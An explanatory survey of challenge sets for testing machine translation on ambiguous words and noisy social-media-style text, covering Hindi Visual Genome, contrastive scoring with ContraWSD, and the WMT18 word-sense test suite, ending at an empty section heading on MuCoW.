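# Challenge sets for machine translation of ambiguous words and noisy text

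## Ambiguous words, noisy text and how translation systems are tested

Researchers usually compare machine translation systems by having them translate the same few thousand sentences of ordinary text and averaging a score over the results. Because one can learn little from that average about how a system handles any particular difficulty, researchers also build challenge sets, which are collections of test sentences chosen because each contains one known difficulty. Two such difficulties are lexical ambiguity, where a word has several meanings that call for different translations, and noise, which covers misspellings, missing letters or words, and other departures from standard writing. The two often occur together in social media captions, which tend to be short, carelessly typed and attached to a picture.

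### Why a translator has to choose

The English noun "court" can mean a place where people play tennis or a place where judges sit. A translator into German has to know which, because German uses *Platz* for the first and *Gericht* for the second. *Hindi Visual Genome* (Parida, Bojar and Dash, 2019) gives "mouse" as an example for Hindi, where the right word depends on whether the writer means the rodent or the computer device. Each such meaning is called a word sense, and choosing the one that fits the context is called disambiguation.

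Whether a translator must choose between a word's meanings depends on the language pair. German *Stelle* can mean a job or a place, but English "position" covers both, so a translator into English can keep the ambiguity. Martelli, Perrella and colleagues (2024) report in *DIBIMT* that the builders of an earlier test excluded the word for this reason. The direction of translation also matters. English "know" corresponds to two French verbs, *savoir* and *connaître*, and the grammar of what follows "know" determines which is right. *A Challenge Set for French --> English Machine Translation* (2018) uses this example to explain why a test for one direction does not work for the other.

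Martelli and colleagues call a system's choice of the wrong sense of a word a disambiguation error. In February 2023 they gave the commercial translator DeepL the sentence "An example is the best agency of instruction". DeepL translated "agency" into Italian as *agenzia*, which means an office, when the sentence needed *mezzo* or *modo*, a means or a way. As in this example, systems tend to choose a word's most common sense when the writer has used a rarer one.

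### When the sentence settles the meaning

One caption that Parida and colleagues collected reads "a professional tennis court". "Court" can also mean a court of law, but "tennis" rules that out. When the rest of the sentence settles the meaning like this, the ambiguity is text-resolvable. *Impact of Visual Context on Noisy Multimodal NMT* (Gain, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "The color of the court is red", which could describe a courtroom or a tennis court. This ambiguity is visually dependent, because the sentence leaves it open but an accompanying picture would settle it. A preceding sentence about a tennis club would also settle it, but captions seldom have one.

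A text-only model, which receives the source sentence but no image, can in principle translate every text-resolvable case correctly, but it can only guess on a visually dependent sentence. If it guesses the most common sense, it will often be right, simply because writers usually mean that sense. Gain and colleagues make the related point that an ambiguous word does not necessarily make its sentence ambiguous. A test built by searching for ambiguous words will therefore contain both kinds of sentence, and a good score on it is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the sentences needed the picture.

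The border between the two is not perfectly sharp. Parida and colleagues show two captions with the word "penalty": "Street sign advising of penalty", where it means a fine, and "The penalty box is white lined", where it is a football term. They concede that "street" and "white lined" may be enough for a translation system to choose correctly without the image. Those clues are weaker than "tennis", and they help only a reader or model that knows something about street signs and football pitches. A sentence that a weak model can only guess at may therefore be text-resolvable for a strong one.

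### What a misspelling does to the input

To imitate the way people type on social media, Gain and colleagues wrote a procedure that randomly drops articles and vowels and alters doubled letters. It can turn the caption "a professional tennis court" into "professional tenis court" or, with more errors, "a profssional tnnis curt". Another caption, "Tall metal lightpost", might become "Tal mtal lightpost". The tennis caption shows how noise and ambiguity interact. "Court" can also mean a court of law, and only the word "tennis" rules out that meaning. The noise misspells "tennis" and turns "court" into "curt", a different English word.

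People read past such errors with little effort. Translation models have more trouble, because most of them don't take individual letters as input. Software first cuts the text into word pieces, or subword tokens, usually by a method called byte pair encoding, which *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted from data compression. The method first splits every word of a training text into single characters. It then counts all adjacent pairs, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats these two steps for a preset number of rounds. Frequent words end up as a single piece, while rare words stay in fragments. The model represents each piece by its own learned list of numbers, so two spellings that look alike to a person may have nothing in common as input.

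*Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations* (Salesky, Etter and Post, 2021) shows how a typo can change a translation model's input. With a vocabulary of about 5,000 pieces, "language" is a single piece, but the misspelling "langauge" is split into four (la, ng, au, ge). The model then has to infer the intended word from these fragments and the rest of the sentence.

Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, measured the effect on whole texts. For a small English-to-French model, clean English averaged 1.25 pieces per word, and this rose to 2.71 when the researchers replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. For GPT-3.5, a much larger model from OpenAI, the average rose from 1.24 to 2.23. Even deleting a letter, which shortens the text, makes the sequence of pieces longer.

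### Four kinds of translation system

The small model in that comparison belongs to the OPUS-MT family. The developers train each model from scratch for a single language pair on parallel text, which consists of sentences in one language matched with their translations in another. The models Peters and Martins used have between 74 and 235 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Such models often do well where parallel text is plentiful but struggle where it is scarce.

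Large multilingual translation models ease that shortage by training on many languages together, so that a language with little data benefits from the others. NLLB and IndicTrans are two such models, and both only translate. NLLB covers 202 languages, and the version that Peters and Martins tested has 3.3 billion parameters. IndicTrans, which Gain and colleagues used as their starting point, was trained on 49.6 million sentence pairs between English and 11 Indian languages.

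A general large language model first learns, in pre-training, to predict the next token of a very large general corpus. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller and more specific collection, then teaches it to follow instructions. The user asks it for a translation and includes the source sentence in the request. GPT-3.5 works this way. TowerInstruct, with 7 billion parameters, is closer to the dedicated translation systems because its developers adapted a general model, Llama 2, for translation among ten languages.

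Any of these models is text-only if it receives only the sentence. Multimodal translation adds an image. In the systems that Gain and colleagues built, an image network cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, which the translation network combines with the numbers for the words. Many general language models now accept pictures as well. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand (Correct) Captions* (2025) describes a competition task in which entrants received an English caption and an image with a marked rectangle, and had to produce a caption in an Indian language. They could use the caption, the image or both. If a system does no better with both than with the caption alone, either the caption was sufficient or the system didn't use the picture, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

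### Standard test sets and what they miss

A standard test set pairs sentences from ordinary text with human reference translations, to which the system's output is compared. The best-known test sets come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Popescu-Belis (2019) observed in *Context in Neural Machine Translation* that most researchers who proposed a new model scored it on WMT data with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with its reference. Human judges generally assessed systems only once a year, at organised evaluations. Many researchers now also report COMET, a score from a neural network trained to predict human judgements of quality.

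A random sample of real text is the right tool for predicting how a system will do on more text of the same kind, but few of its sentences will contain any particular difficulty, because few sentences in real text do. Suppose that one sentence in three hundred uses a word in a sense that systems tend to miss. The 2014 WMT test set for English to French has 3,003 sentences, so about ten would be of this kind. If one system got all ten right and another got all ten wrong, they would differ on a third of one percent of the sentences, which is too little to show in an average.

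As systems improved, the samples also became too easy overall. Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, examined the scores that human judges gave at WMT 2024. The best system for each language almost always got between 90 and 100 out of 100, and the top English-to-Spanish systems made hardly any errors. *North Small Translate* (2026), Cohere's report on a new translation model, tests the same system on the WMT sets of 2024 and 2026. For languages with plentiful data, it finds the older set nearly solved and the newer one much harder. The comparison is rough because the judges and months differed between the two evaluations, but it agrees with Proietti and colleagues' findings.

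Their own remedy was a model that predicts from the source text alone how badly systems will translate it, so that a test builder can keep the texts with the worst predictions. This makes the test harder, but it favours long texts, headlines and tangled quotations, and a failure on one of them does not point to any cause. Failures on a challenge set are informative in this way because its builder has decided beforehand what each sentence will test.

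### From test suites to challenge sets

Margaret King and Kirsten Falkedal wrote about test suites for machine translation in 1990. Tests for ambiguous words followed twenty years later, and Martelli and colleagues trace the history of these tests. In one from 2010, systems had to supply a Spanish substitute for one word in an English sentence; the test part covered 100 words. In another, which covered 20 nouns, systems chose from a list of candidate translations. Neither required a translation of the whole sentence.

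Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) popularised the term "challenge set" in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*. They wrote 108 short English sentences, each testing one point where French grammar or usage differs from English. They made sure that almost every word occurred at least 100 times in the training data, so that nobody could blame a failure on unfamiliar vocabulary. Three bilingual judges answered one yes-or-no question about each translation. For "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us", the question was whether the French verb agreed with its subject. The judges ignored mistakes elsewhere in the sentence. All three gave the same answer for 89% of the translations.

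Isabelle and colleagues compared two phrase-based systems, an older type that builds translations from fragments of earlier translations, with their own neural system and Google's.

| System | BLEU on the WMT 2014 test set | Challenge set passed |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based, less French text | 34.2 | 31% |
| Phrase-based, more French text | 36.5 | 32% |
| Neural | 36.9 | 53% |
| Google, neural | not measured | 68% |

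The extra French text raised the BLEU score by 2.3 points but added almost nothing to the challenge set score. The change to a neural network raised BLEU by only 0.4 points, but it raised the challenge set score by 21 percentage points, or about 23 of the 108 sentences. Both neural systems correctly translated all five sentences testing verbs like "know", whose French translation depends on the rest of the sentence. The researchers' own neural system failed on all six common idioms tested.

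One weakness of a hand-picked collection is that the total score depends on which items the builder included. Popescu-Belis describes a German–English suite from 2017 with about 5,000 segments covering 120 phenomena, including ambiguity. Its builders compared seven systems on some 800 items and got a surprising ranking, probably because 529 of 777 items tested verb tense, aspect or mood, so the total mostly measured how well the systems translated verbs. He thinks that counting each category equally would probably have put Google's system first.

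The other weakness, which Isabelle and colleagues acknowledged, is that their method needs native speakers and does not scale. Contrastive pairs remove the need for human judges by having the model rank a correct translation against a minimally altered wrong one. However, a model may rank the pair correctly and still produce the error when it translates freely.

*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) again tests translations with specific questions, which a language model answers. Contributors submit a difficult text, a correct translation and one or more rules that any good translation must satisfy. The organisers accept an example only if at least eight of ten current systems break a rule. By September 2026 the benchmark had 3,456 examples in 109 languages, and words with several senses were one of the largest categories. In one example, most models translated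 the "paper" that a researcher submits to a workshop as German *Papier*, the material, instead of *Artikel*.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, passed about 42% of a text-only selection of 911 examples. The figure is low by design because contributors kept only examples that systems got wrong, so it does not estimate everyday quality. When Zouhar and colleagues showed the rules to language models before translation, the average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. Some rules state the answer, such as one specifying that "babka" means a pastry. Rules that the models wrote for themselves raised the rate only to 13%.

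## The Hindi Visual Genome challenge set

Parida and colleagues used software to search millions of existing picture captions for ambiguous words, and kept human judgement for the last steps. Isabelle and colleagues, by contrast, wrote their 108 test sentences by hand. Parida and colleagues' challenge set has 1,400 English captions, each with a picture and a Hindi translation. Organisers of translation competitions have used it since 2019, and there are now versions in four more languages.

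The captions come from Visual Genome, a large collection of photographs in which annotators marked rectangular regions and described each one in a few English words, such as "a red ball in the air". Parida and colleagues first built an ordinary corpus from it. They picked 31,525 photographs at random, with one caption for each, and translated the captions into Hindi with a neural system trained for the purpose. Volunteers corrected the translations on a website that showed them the photograph. The researchers checked the corrections and split the captions at random into 28,932 for training, 998 for tuning a system and 1,595 for testing.

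To illustrate why pictures might help, the Hindi Visual Genome paper uses the caption "Two lambs lying in the sun", which a baseline system translated into Hindi as two lambs telling lies. Other captions of the same photograph, such as "Sheep eating grass", don't strictly rule out this reading, but the photograph does. A human translator would hardly need the photograph, though, since real lambs can't tell lies.

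### The search for ambiguous words

If an English word such as "court" has two unrelated meanings, its Hindi translations tend to fall into two groups that have little in common. Software can look for such groups without knowing anything else about the word, and Parida and colleagues used this idea to search for ambiguous words.

They began by translating all 3.15 million distinct captions in Visual Genome with Google Translate. They then ran GIZA++, a program that estimates which Hindi word corresponds to which English word from the words that repeatedly appear together in the same sentence pairs. They ran it in both directions, English to Hindi and Hindi to English, and kept only the links that both runs produced. This loses some true links but lets in fewer false ones.

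Gathering the links produced a dictionary that listed every Hindi word Google Translate had used for each English word. Parida and colleagues do not print the entries, but the one for "court" could, for example, hold four words. *Adalat* and *nyayalaya* both mean a court of law, *maidan* means a playing field, and *kort* is an English borrowing that Hindi speakers use for tennis courts.

To measure how close these words are in meaning, the researchers then trained word2vec on about 45 million Hindi sentences. Word2vec gives each word an embedding, a list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, so the embeddings of *adalat* and *nyayalaya* should be close together and far from that of *maidan*.

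The researchers then used K-means, a standard procedure, to sort the Hindi words into K groups. K-means assigns each word to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average position of its words, and repeats until nothing changes. K has to be chosen beforehand, and ideally it equals the number of Hindi senses of the English word. The researchers did not know that number, so they ran the procedure with every K from 2 to 6. With K = 2, "court" should split into a legal group and a sporting group.

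The split is probably less clear in practice. Word2vec gives each spelling a single embedding, and Hindi newspapers also write *kort* for courts of law, as in the name of the Supreme Court. The embedding of *kort* therefore mixes the tennis and legal senses and may lie quite near that of *adalat*, but "court" still made the final list.

### Three indices and one average

To rank the English words by ambiguity, Parida and colleagues computed three standard indices of how cleanly the Hindi translations separate into groups.

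- The silhouette score takes each Hindi word and finds its average distance *a* to the other words in its group and its average distance *b* to the words in the nearest other group. The word's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. The average over all words lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better.
- The Davies–Bouldin index adds the spreads of two groups and divides the sum by the distance between their centres. It does this for each group and its least well separated neighbour, then averages. Zero is the best possible value, so lower is better.
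- The Calinski–Harabasz index is [*B*/(*K* − 1)] / [*W*/(*n* − *K*)], where *n* is the number of Hindi words. *W* adds up the squared distances of the words from their own group's centre. *B* adds up the squared distances of the group centres from the overall centre, counting each centre once for every word in its group. Higher is better, and there is no upper limit.

A small invented example shows the effect of averaging them. The four Hindi words for "court" lie on a line, with the legal words at 0 and 1 and the sporting words at 9 and 10. Another English word has no distinct senses, and its four translations lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3. With K = 2, the best grouping in both cases pairs the lower two words and the upper two. For "court", *B* is 81 and *W* is 1, so the Calinski–Harabasz index is 81 divided by ½, or 162.

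| Index | Better when | "Court" (0, 1, 9, 10) | Word without distinct senses (0, 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | higher | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Davies–Bouldin | lower | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Calinski–Harabasz | higher | 162 | 8 |
| Simple average of the three | | 54.3 | 3.0 |

The average ranks the two words correctly, but only because the Calinski–Harabasz index makes up nearly all of it. The silhouette score has little effect, and the Davies–Bouldin index works against the correct ranking because it adds more to the score of the word without distinct senses than to that of "court".

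The dominant index also rises with the number of translations. If "court" had eight Hindi translations, two at each of the four positions, the groups would be no further apart, yet the index would be 486. A ranking that follows this index favours English words with long lists of translations, and mistakes by Google Translate lengthen these lists.

Parida and colleagues write only that they mixed the scores with a simple average. They mention no rescaling and no change of sign for the Davies–Bouldin index, although they may have done both. They also don't say how they combined the results for the five values of K, or how far down the ranked list they went.

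The researchers checked the ranked words by hand and kept those for which a translator might need a picture. This reduced the ranking's errors by removing words that ranked too high, but it could not bring back words that ranked too low. "Mouse", the paper's opening example of an ambiguous word, is not on the final list.

Google Translate, used for the first step, received only the text of the captions. An English word could therefore end up with two separate groups of Hindi translations only if Google Translate rendered it differently in different captions, presumably because the surrounding words differed. If it had always picked the same Hindi word for "mouse", the search would have missed the ambiguity. As a result, the method favours words whose meaning is at least sometimes clear from the text, and a picture is least useful for those words.

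### What the 1,400 captions contain

The search produced 19 words. For each one, the researchers took captions from Visual Genome roughly in proportion to how often the word occurs there and had the Hindi translations checked as before.

| Words (number of captions) | Captions in total |
|---|---|
| stand (180), court (179), players (137), cross (137), second (117), block (116) | 866 |
| fast (73), characters (70), stamp (60), date (56), fine (45), forms (44), English (42), fair (41) | 431 |
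| press (35), springs (30), models (25), forces (9), penalty (4) | 103 |

The six most common words account for 62% of the captions, so a system's score on the whole set mostly reflects how it handles those six. "Forces" and "penalty" have too few captions to support any conclusion about them.

Many of the captions are easy to understand without a picture. The copy of the set on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, *challenge enHindi*, includes "front springs of motocross motorcycle" and "gold religious cross on top of golden ball". "The cross is black" leaves the kind of cross open, but its reference translation uses the same borrowed word, *kros*, as the reference for the religious cross, so a translator who writes *kros* doesn't have to decide which kind is meant. The Hindi reference for another caption, "crosswalk for pedestrians to cross", means "crosswalk for pedestrians", so it contains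 no translation of "cross" for a system to match.

Some captions do depend on the picture. *ViTA* (Gupta, Gautam and Mamidi, 2021) gives the example "A large pipe extending from the wall of the court". The caption could describe a courthouse, and a text-only model translated "court" as *adalat*, a court of law. The paper's own system also received the names of objects that a detection program had found in the photograph, including "racket", and translated the word as *kort*, a sports court. This help is less often available on the challenge set, where the detector's list included about 28% of the things named in the captions, compared with 46% to 48% in the other parts of the corpus.

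In their July 2019 preprint, Parida and colleagues wrote that the 1,400 captions need images for disambiguation. They were more cautious in the journal version, writing only that the captions are more likely to benefit from images. In both versions, they explain that they kept captions such as the two about a "penalty" because Visual Genome was too small for them to use only captions whose text doesn't make the ambiguous word's meaning clear. They suggest a stricter future test in which a system would be given only the image and the ambiguous word.

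In *Hindi Visual Genome 1.1*, the corrected 2020 edition, Parida and Bojar say more openly that the surrounding words often contain enough cues. The project page of UFAL, the Charles University institute in Prague that publishes the data, gives "The tennis court is made up of sand and dirt" as its sample challenge item and notes that the picture is not always necessary.

The challenge set also overlaps with the training data. Seven of its 1,400 captions, among them "a professional tennis court", occur in both with the same picture, but so few can hardly affect an average. Another 359 photographs appear in both sets with different regions and captions. This could matter more for multimodal systems, which will already have been fine-tuned on those photographs.

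The subject matter of the training captions may give systems a larger and less visible advantage. *Hausa Visual Genome* (Abdulmumin, Dash and colleagues, 2022), which describes a translation of the whole corpus into Hausa, reports that most of the training captions are about sport, mainly tennis. A system fine-tuned on them can learn that "court" means a place to play, and would then probably be right on most of the 179 "court" captions without using the rest of the sentence or the picture.

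### Versions in Bengali, Malayalam, Hausa and Odia

The four other versions keep the English captions and the pictures and replace only the Hindi, using different translation methods. Sen, Parida and colleagues report in *Bengali Visual Genome 1.0* (2022) that native speakers translated the captions from scratch while looking at the pictures. For *Malayalam Visual Genome 1.0* (2021), Parida and Bojar used machine translation and had people correct the output, and UFAL describes the same procedure for Odia. Abdulmumin and colleagues had Hausa volunteers correct Google Translate output, then checked 3,500 of the results and found that the volunteers had left obvious errors in a small number of cases.

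Every version tests the same 19 words, which are ambiguous when translated into Hindi. Some of them also cause trouble in other languages. Abdulmumin and colleagues show that Google Translate rendered "court" in the caption "four men on court" as *kotu*, the Hausa word for a court of law, although the men are standing on a playing field. In another caption, "second story of house", it translated "second", one of the 19 words, correctly but rendered "story" as a tale. "Story" is not on the list because the search for ambiguous words covered only Hindi. Nobody has repeated the search for the other four languages, so their versions may well include words that pose no difficulty and leave out others that do.

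The translations vary in quality. In *A Picture is Worth a Thousand (Correct) Captions*, Betala and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge every training caption in four of the languages, showing it the relevant part of each photograph. They replaced a translation if the model marked it as wrong with a confidence of at least 0.7.

| Language | How translators made the version | Training translations replaced |
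|---|---|---|
| Hindi | corrected machine translation | 16.3% |
| Bengali | by hand, without machine translation | 16.1% |
| Malayalam | corrected machine translation | 24.0% |
| Odia | corrected machine translation | 12.0% |
| Hausa | corrected machine translation | not checked |

A model judged the captions, but a native Hindi speaker on the team also read 1,000 of the Hindi training captions and found the same kinds of error. The method of translation does not explain the differences, since the Bengali version, which people wrote from scratch, is no better than the Hindi one. The model attributed about a quarter of the errors, or 4% to 5% of all the captions it judged, to missing visual context. For example, "dish" can mean food or a container. However, this category was broad, covering colours, left and right, and the gender of people in the picture, and it automatically included empty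 translations.

Most of the published results on these sets come from yearly competitions. UFAL's *WAT2019 Multi-Modal Translation Task* (2019) describes the first, at the Workshop on Asian Translation (WAT). The organisers released the challenge captions on August 3 and required translations by August 10 so that nobody could tune a system on them. Because the English captions were already public in Visual Genome, entrants also had to declare whether they had trained on it. The set and its Hindi references are now freely available, so a recent language model may have been pre-trained on both.

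The competition added Malayalam in 2021. *Silo NLP's Participation at WAT2022* (2022) describes one team's entries for Hindi, Malayalam and Bengali the following year. In 2024 the task moved to the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), with Hausa as a fourth language. Seven teams took part, according to *Findings of WMT2024 English-to-Low Resource Multimodal Translation Task* (Parida, Bojar and colleagues, 2024).

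The organisers rank entries by their average BLEU score and a similar measure, neither of which scores the ambiguous word separately. In 2024 they had two judges per language grade 200 randomly chosen translations from some of the systems. On the Bengali challenge set, both judges gave the top grade more often to a system with a BLEU score of 21.7 than to one with 33.9.

In 2025 the task returned to WAT with Odia in place of Hausa. Three teams took part, and the organisers had no time for human grading. Parida and Bojar (2025), in *Findings of WAT2025 English-to-Indic Multimodal Translation Task*, found that systems using only the text generally scored higher than those that also used the picture. This is roughly what one would expect if most captions can be translated without their pictures.

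### How many captions need the picture

Gain and colleagues tried to measure that proportion. They showed annotators the English caption, the reference translation and the picture for the first 50 items of the challenge, test and training sets, in Hindi and Bengali, and asked whether the picture was needed. Annotators were to answer "yes" if they would have been confused or translated the caption differently without the picture, and "no" if it made no difference. "Maybe" meant that the picture cleared up a doubt but they would have written the same translation without it. "Not reflected" meant that the picture would have allowed a better translation but the reference didn't make use of it.

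| Was the picture needed? | Challenge set | Random test set | Training set | 95% range for the challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6% | 0% | 0% | 2% to 16% |
| Maybe | 4% | 4% | 10% | 1% to 13% |
| No | 84% | 94% | 90% | 71% to 92% |
| Not reflected | 6% | 2% | 0% | 2% to 16% |

The ranges in the last column follow from the sample size. Six percent of 50 is three captions, and another 50 captions might easily have contained one such item or six. The usual formula for the standard error of a share, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives √(0.06 × 0.94/50), or 3.4 percentage points. Going two standard errors in each direction gives a range from about −1% to 13%, which includes impossible negative shares because the formula breaks down when the count is this small. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains the true shares that would make three in 50 an unsurprising result, which run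 from 2% to 16%, or between about 30 and 230 of the 1,400 captions in the full set.

Even this range assumes a random sample, but Gain and colleagues took the first 50 items in the file. The copy on Hugging Face lists the ambiguous words in mixed order, so the sample probably covers more than one or two of them, but it could still be biased.

The annotation procedure could also have lowered the count. Annotators saw the picture and a finished translation while deciding whether the text alone would have been enough, and a meaning tends to look obvious once one knows it. It would be safer to have them translate the caption before seeing the picture.

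The challenge sample had three captions that need a picture and the random test sample had none, but the samples are too small to show that such captions are more common in the challenge set. If they were equally common in both sets, all three would fall in the challenge sample by chance about one time in eight.

The builders' suspicion that most of the challenge set is text-resolvable does hold up, unless the first 50 captions are very untypical. The annotators did not need the picture for 42 of those 50, and the lower end of the range for that share is 71%. *Towards Improving Multimodal Machine Translation with LLMs* (2026) likewise lists Visual Genome among the datasets that do not always require a model to use the picture, and points to CoMMuTE, a newer set designed to require it.

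The picture mattered for six of the 50 captions, counting both the "yes" and the "not reflected" answers. That is 12%, with a range from 6% to 24%. In three of those six, the reference translation ignores the picture.

Gain and colleagues give an example from the Bengali challenge set, a caption containing the word "character". The photograph shows a banner with writing on it, so the word means a written sign. The reference uses a Bengali word for the protagonist of a film or story, even though the Bengali translators could see the pictures. Scoring against this reference would penalize a system that used the photograph to choose the right word and reward a text-only system that guessed "protagonist".

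## ContraWSD and MuCoW: does the model prefer the right word sense?

The organisers of the Hindi Visual Genome competitions compare a system's whole translation with a reference, so the score depends on the rest of the sentence as well as the ambiguous word. Contrastive scoring isolates the ambiguous word by taking ready-made translations that differ only in how they render it and checking which one the model gives the highest probability. The two major collections for this purpose, ContraWSD and MuCoW, cover mostly European languages and contain no pictures.

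### How contrastive scoring works

A neural translation model generates its output one word piece at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every piece in its vocabulary, based on the source sentence and the pieces so far. Software normally uses these probabilities to build a translation. In contrastive scoring, the tester instead supplies a complete translation and records the probability the model assigns to each piece.

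Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, give the usual formula for the score of a translation *Y* of a source sentence *X*:

score(*Y* | *X*) = (1/|*Y*|) · Σ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *X*, *y*₁, …, *yᵢ*₋₁)

Here *yᵢ* is the *i*-th piece of the translation and |*Y*| is the number of pieces. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Each extra piece lowers the sum, so longer translations would tend to score lower without the division by |*Y*|.

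*An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms* (2018) illustrates the method with the German noun *Schlange*, which can mean a snake or a line of people. Suppose the source sentence is *Die Schlange vor der Bäckerei war lang*. The correct translation is "The line outside the bakery was long", and the wrong variants have "snake" or "serpent" in place of "line". The model passes this item if

score("The line …" | *X*) > score("The snake …" | *X*)

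and if "line" also beats "serpent". In general, the correct translation has to score higher than every wrong variant, and a model's accuracy is the percentage of items it passes. Nobody has to judge a translation, so a test can have thousands of items. The builders of CoMMuTE later applied the same method to sentences with pictures.

### ContraWSD

Rios Gonzales, Mascarell and Sennrich (2017), in *Improving Word Sense Disambiguation in Neural Machine Translation with Sense Embeddings*, introduced ContraWSD for translation from German into English and French. Together, the English and French parts cover 65 ambiguous German words. *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports 7,359 items with 84 word senses in the English part and 6,746 items with 71 senses in the French part. Each English item has 3.5 wrong translations on average, so a model that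 ranked the translations at random would pass about a quarter of the items.

All the ambiguous words in ContraWSD are nouns, because a model could tell a noun sense from a verb sense by grammar alone. The wrong variants were also chosen to avoid errors that grammar or sound would give away, such as "an snake". Finding enough examples of rare senses required searching a large amount of translated text, including books, news articles and United Nations transcripts. Rare senses are therefore much more common in ContraWSD than in ordinary text, so a model's accuracy on it is probably lower than the share of ambiguous nouns it gets right in everyday use.

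Researchers have since tested newer models on the English part. *The MUCOW test suite at WMT 2019* (Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann, 2019) compared a recurrent network, an older design that processes words one after another, with a Transformer, the design behind most current language models. *Widening the Representation Bottleneck in Neural Machine Translation with Lexical Shortcuts* (2019) gained 0.7 points by connecting the word embeddings of a stronger Transformer directly to other layers. *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation* (Post and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2023) used a much larger Transformer and about 415 million lines of training text, more than half of which had machine-made source sentences.

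| Year | Model | ContraWSD accuracy, German to English |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Rios Gonzales and colleagues | 71.3% |
| 2019 | Recurrent network, Raganato and colleagues | 77.6% |
| 2019 | Transformer, Raganato and colleagues | 86.4% |
| 2019 | Transformer, *Widening the Representation Bottleneck in Neural Machine Translation with Lexical Shortcuts* | 88.8% |
| 2023 | Large Transformer, Post and Junczys-Dowmunt | 97.0% |

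Post and Junczys-Dowmunt call the ranking task more or less solved. Their model scored 97% while receiving only one sentence at a time. If it guessed on sentences that leave the meaning open, and guessed right half the time, such sentences could make up no more than about 6% of the items. So in nearly all ContraWSD items, the sentence alone is probably enough to settle the word's meaning.

### Ranking translations and writing them

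Users of a translation system see only the translation it writes, which may not match any of the test's candidates. In the *Schlange* example, a model might give "line" a probability of 2%, "snake" 1%, and the untranslated German word 90%. The model would pass the item but still produce a bad translation.

Post and Junczys-Dowmunt therefore had their models translate the ContraWSD sentences freely. They counted a translation as correct if it contained the right word from the test item and none of the wrong ones. The model that ranked 97.0% of the items correctly scored only 76.6% by this measure. The gap exaggerates the problem, because a correct synonym counts as a failure and the 76.6% covers only some of the items.

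Ranking is probably still the easier task, because the finished translation gives the model a lot of help. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt showed this effect with German pronouns, where the right choice between *er*, *sie* and *es* can depend on an earlier sentence. When translating freely, a weaker system chose correctly in 47.8% of cases and a stronger one in 70.5%. When each system instead continued a human translation from the word before the pronoun, the weaker one rose to 72.2% and the stronger one only to 71.1%, so the test no longer showed the stronger system's advantage.

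Contrastive scoring can also wrongly suggest that a model makes certain errors. Vamvas and Sennrich tested the implausible idea that English-to-German systems habitually replace nouns with *Ding* ("thing"). They replaced one noun in each of a set of human translations with *Ding* and checked whether models scored the original higher. A small model trained on a larger model's output did so for only 94.7% of the pairs, which would suggest that it overuses *Ding*, although such systems almost never make this error. Human translations contain wordings that the small model would hardly ever produce, and its probabilities for them are unreliable. When Vamvas and Sennrich built the pairs from machine translations instead, its accuracy rose to 98.7%.

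Vamvas and Sennrich did not test word senses, but the correct translations in ContraWSD come from human translators, so a low score there may also be partly an artefact. They recommend pairs based on machine translations for predicting what a system will write, but still consider human-written pairs useful for testing how a model handles unusual wording.

Another problem is that the wrong variants are artificial. "He joined the snake at the bus stop" is an odd English sentence regardless of the German source. A model could give it a low score for that reason alone, without using the source sentence. ContraWSD uses variants that fit the grammar, but this removes only the most obvious clues of this kind. Evaluating a system's own translation avoids the problem.

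### The 2018 successor

In *The Word Sense Disambiguation Test Suite at WMT18*, Rios, Müller and Sennrich (2018), two of whom had helped build ContraWSD a year earlier, had systems translate German sentences from ContraWSD into English. A program then searched each translation for words on a hand-made list. For *Absatz*, which can mean a heel, a paragraph or sales, the list also included forms such as "sold" and "selling" for the sales sense.

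A translation passed if it contained only correct renderings of the ambiguous word, and failed if it contained only renderings of another sense. If the program found both or neither, a person judged the translation. This happened in about 5% of cases, and roughly a quarter of those translations were correct.

The method requires that no English word fit two senses of the German word, so the researchers dropped *Stelle*, which a system could translate as "position" in either sense. After this filtering, the test had 20 nouns with 45 senses in 3,249 sentences, with up to 100 examples per sense.

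| System | Year | Right sense | Wrong sense | Untranslated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh, syntax-based | 2016 | 81.3% | 17.4% | 1.3% |
| Edinburgh, neural | 2016 | 81.1% | 16.5% | 2.4% |
| Edinburgh, neural | 2017 | 86.3% | 11.7% | 2.1% |
| RWTH Aachen, neural | 2018 | 93.6% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| Anonymous rule-based system | 2018 | 51.4% | 47.8% | 0.7% |
| LMU Munich, unsupervised | 2018 | 43.3% | 49.8% | 6.9% |

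The best system's share of wrong senses fell by more than two thirds in two years. The available training text grew about eightfold in 2018, but this explains only part of the improvement. A system from the company Ubiqus that did not use the new text still reached 88.3%, two points more than Edinburgh's 2017 system. Rios and colleagues think that deeper networks also helped. They also caution that developers of the commercial online systems may have trained them on the same texts that the test sentences come from.

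The unsupervised systems, which learn without translated sentence pairs, mostly used one translation per word whatever the context. If every sense had the same number of examples, a system that always did this would get at most 20 of the 45 senses (44%) right. The Munich system scored very close to that. It translated *Preis*, which means "price" or "prize", as "call" almost every time.

### How MuCoW finds ambiguous words

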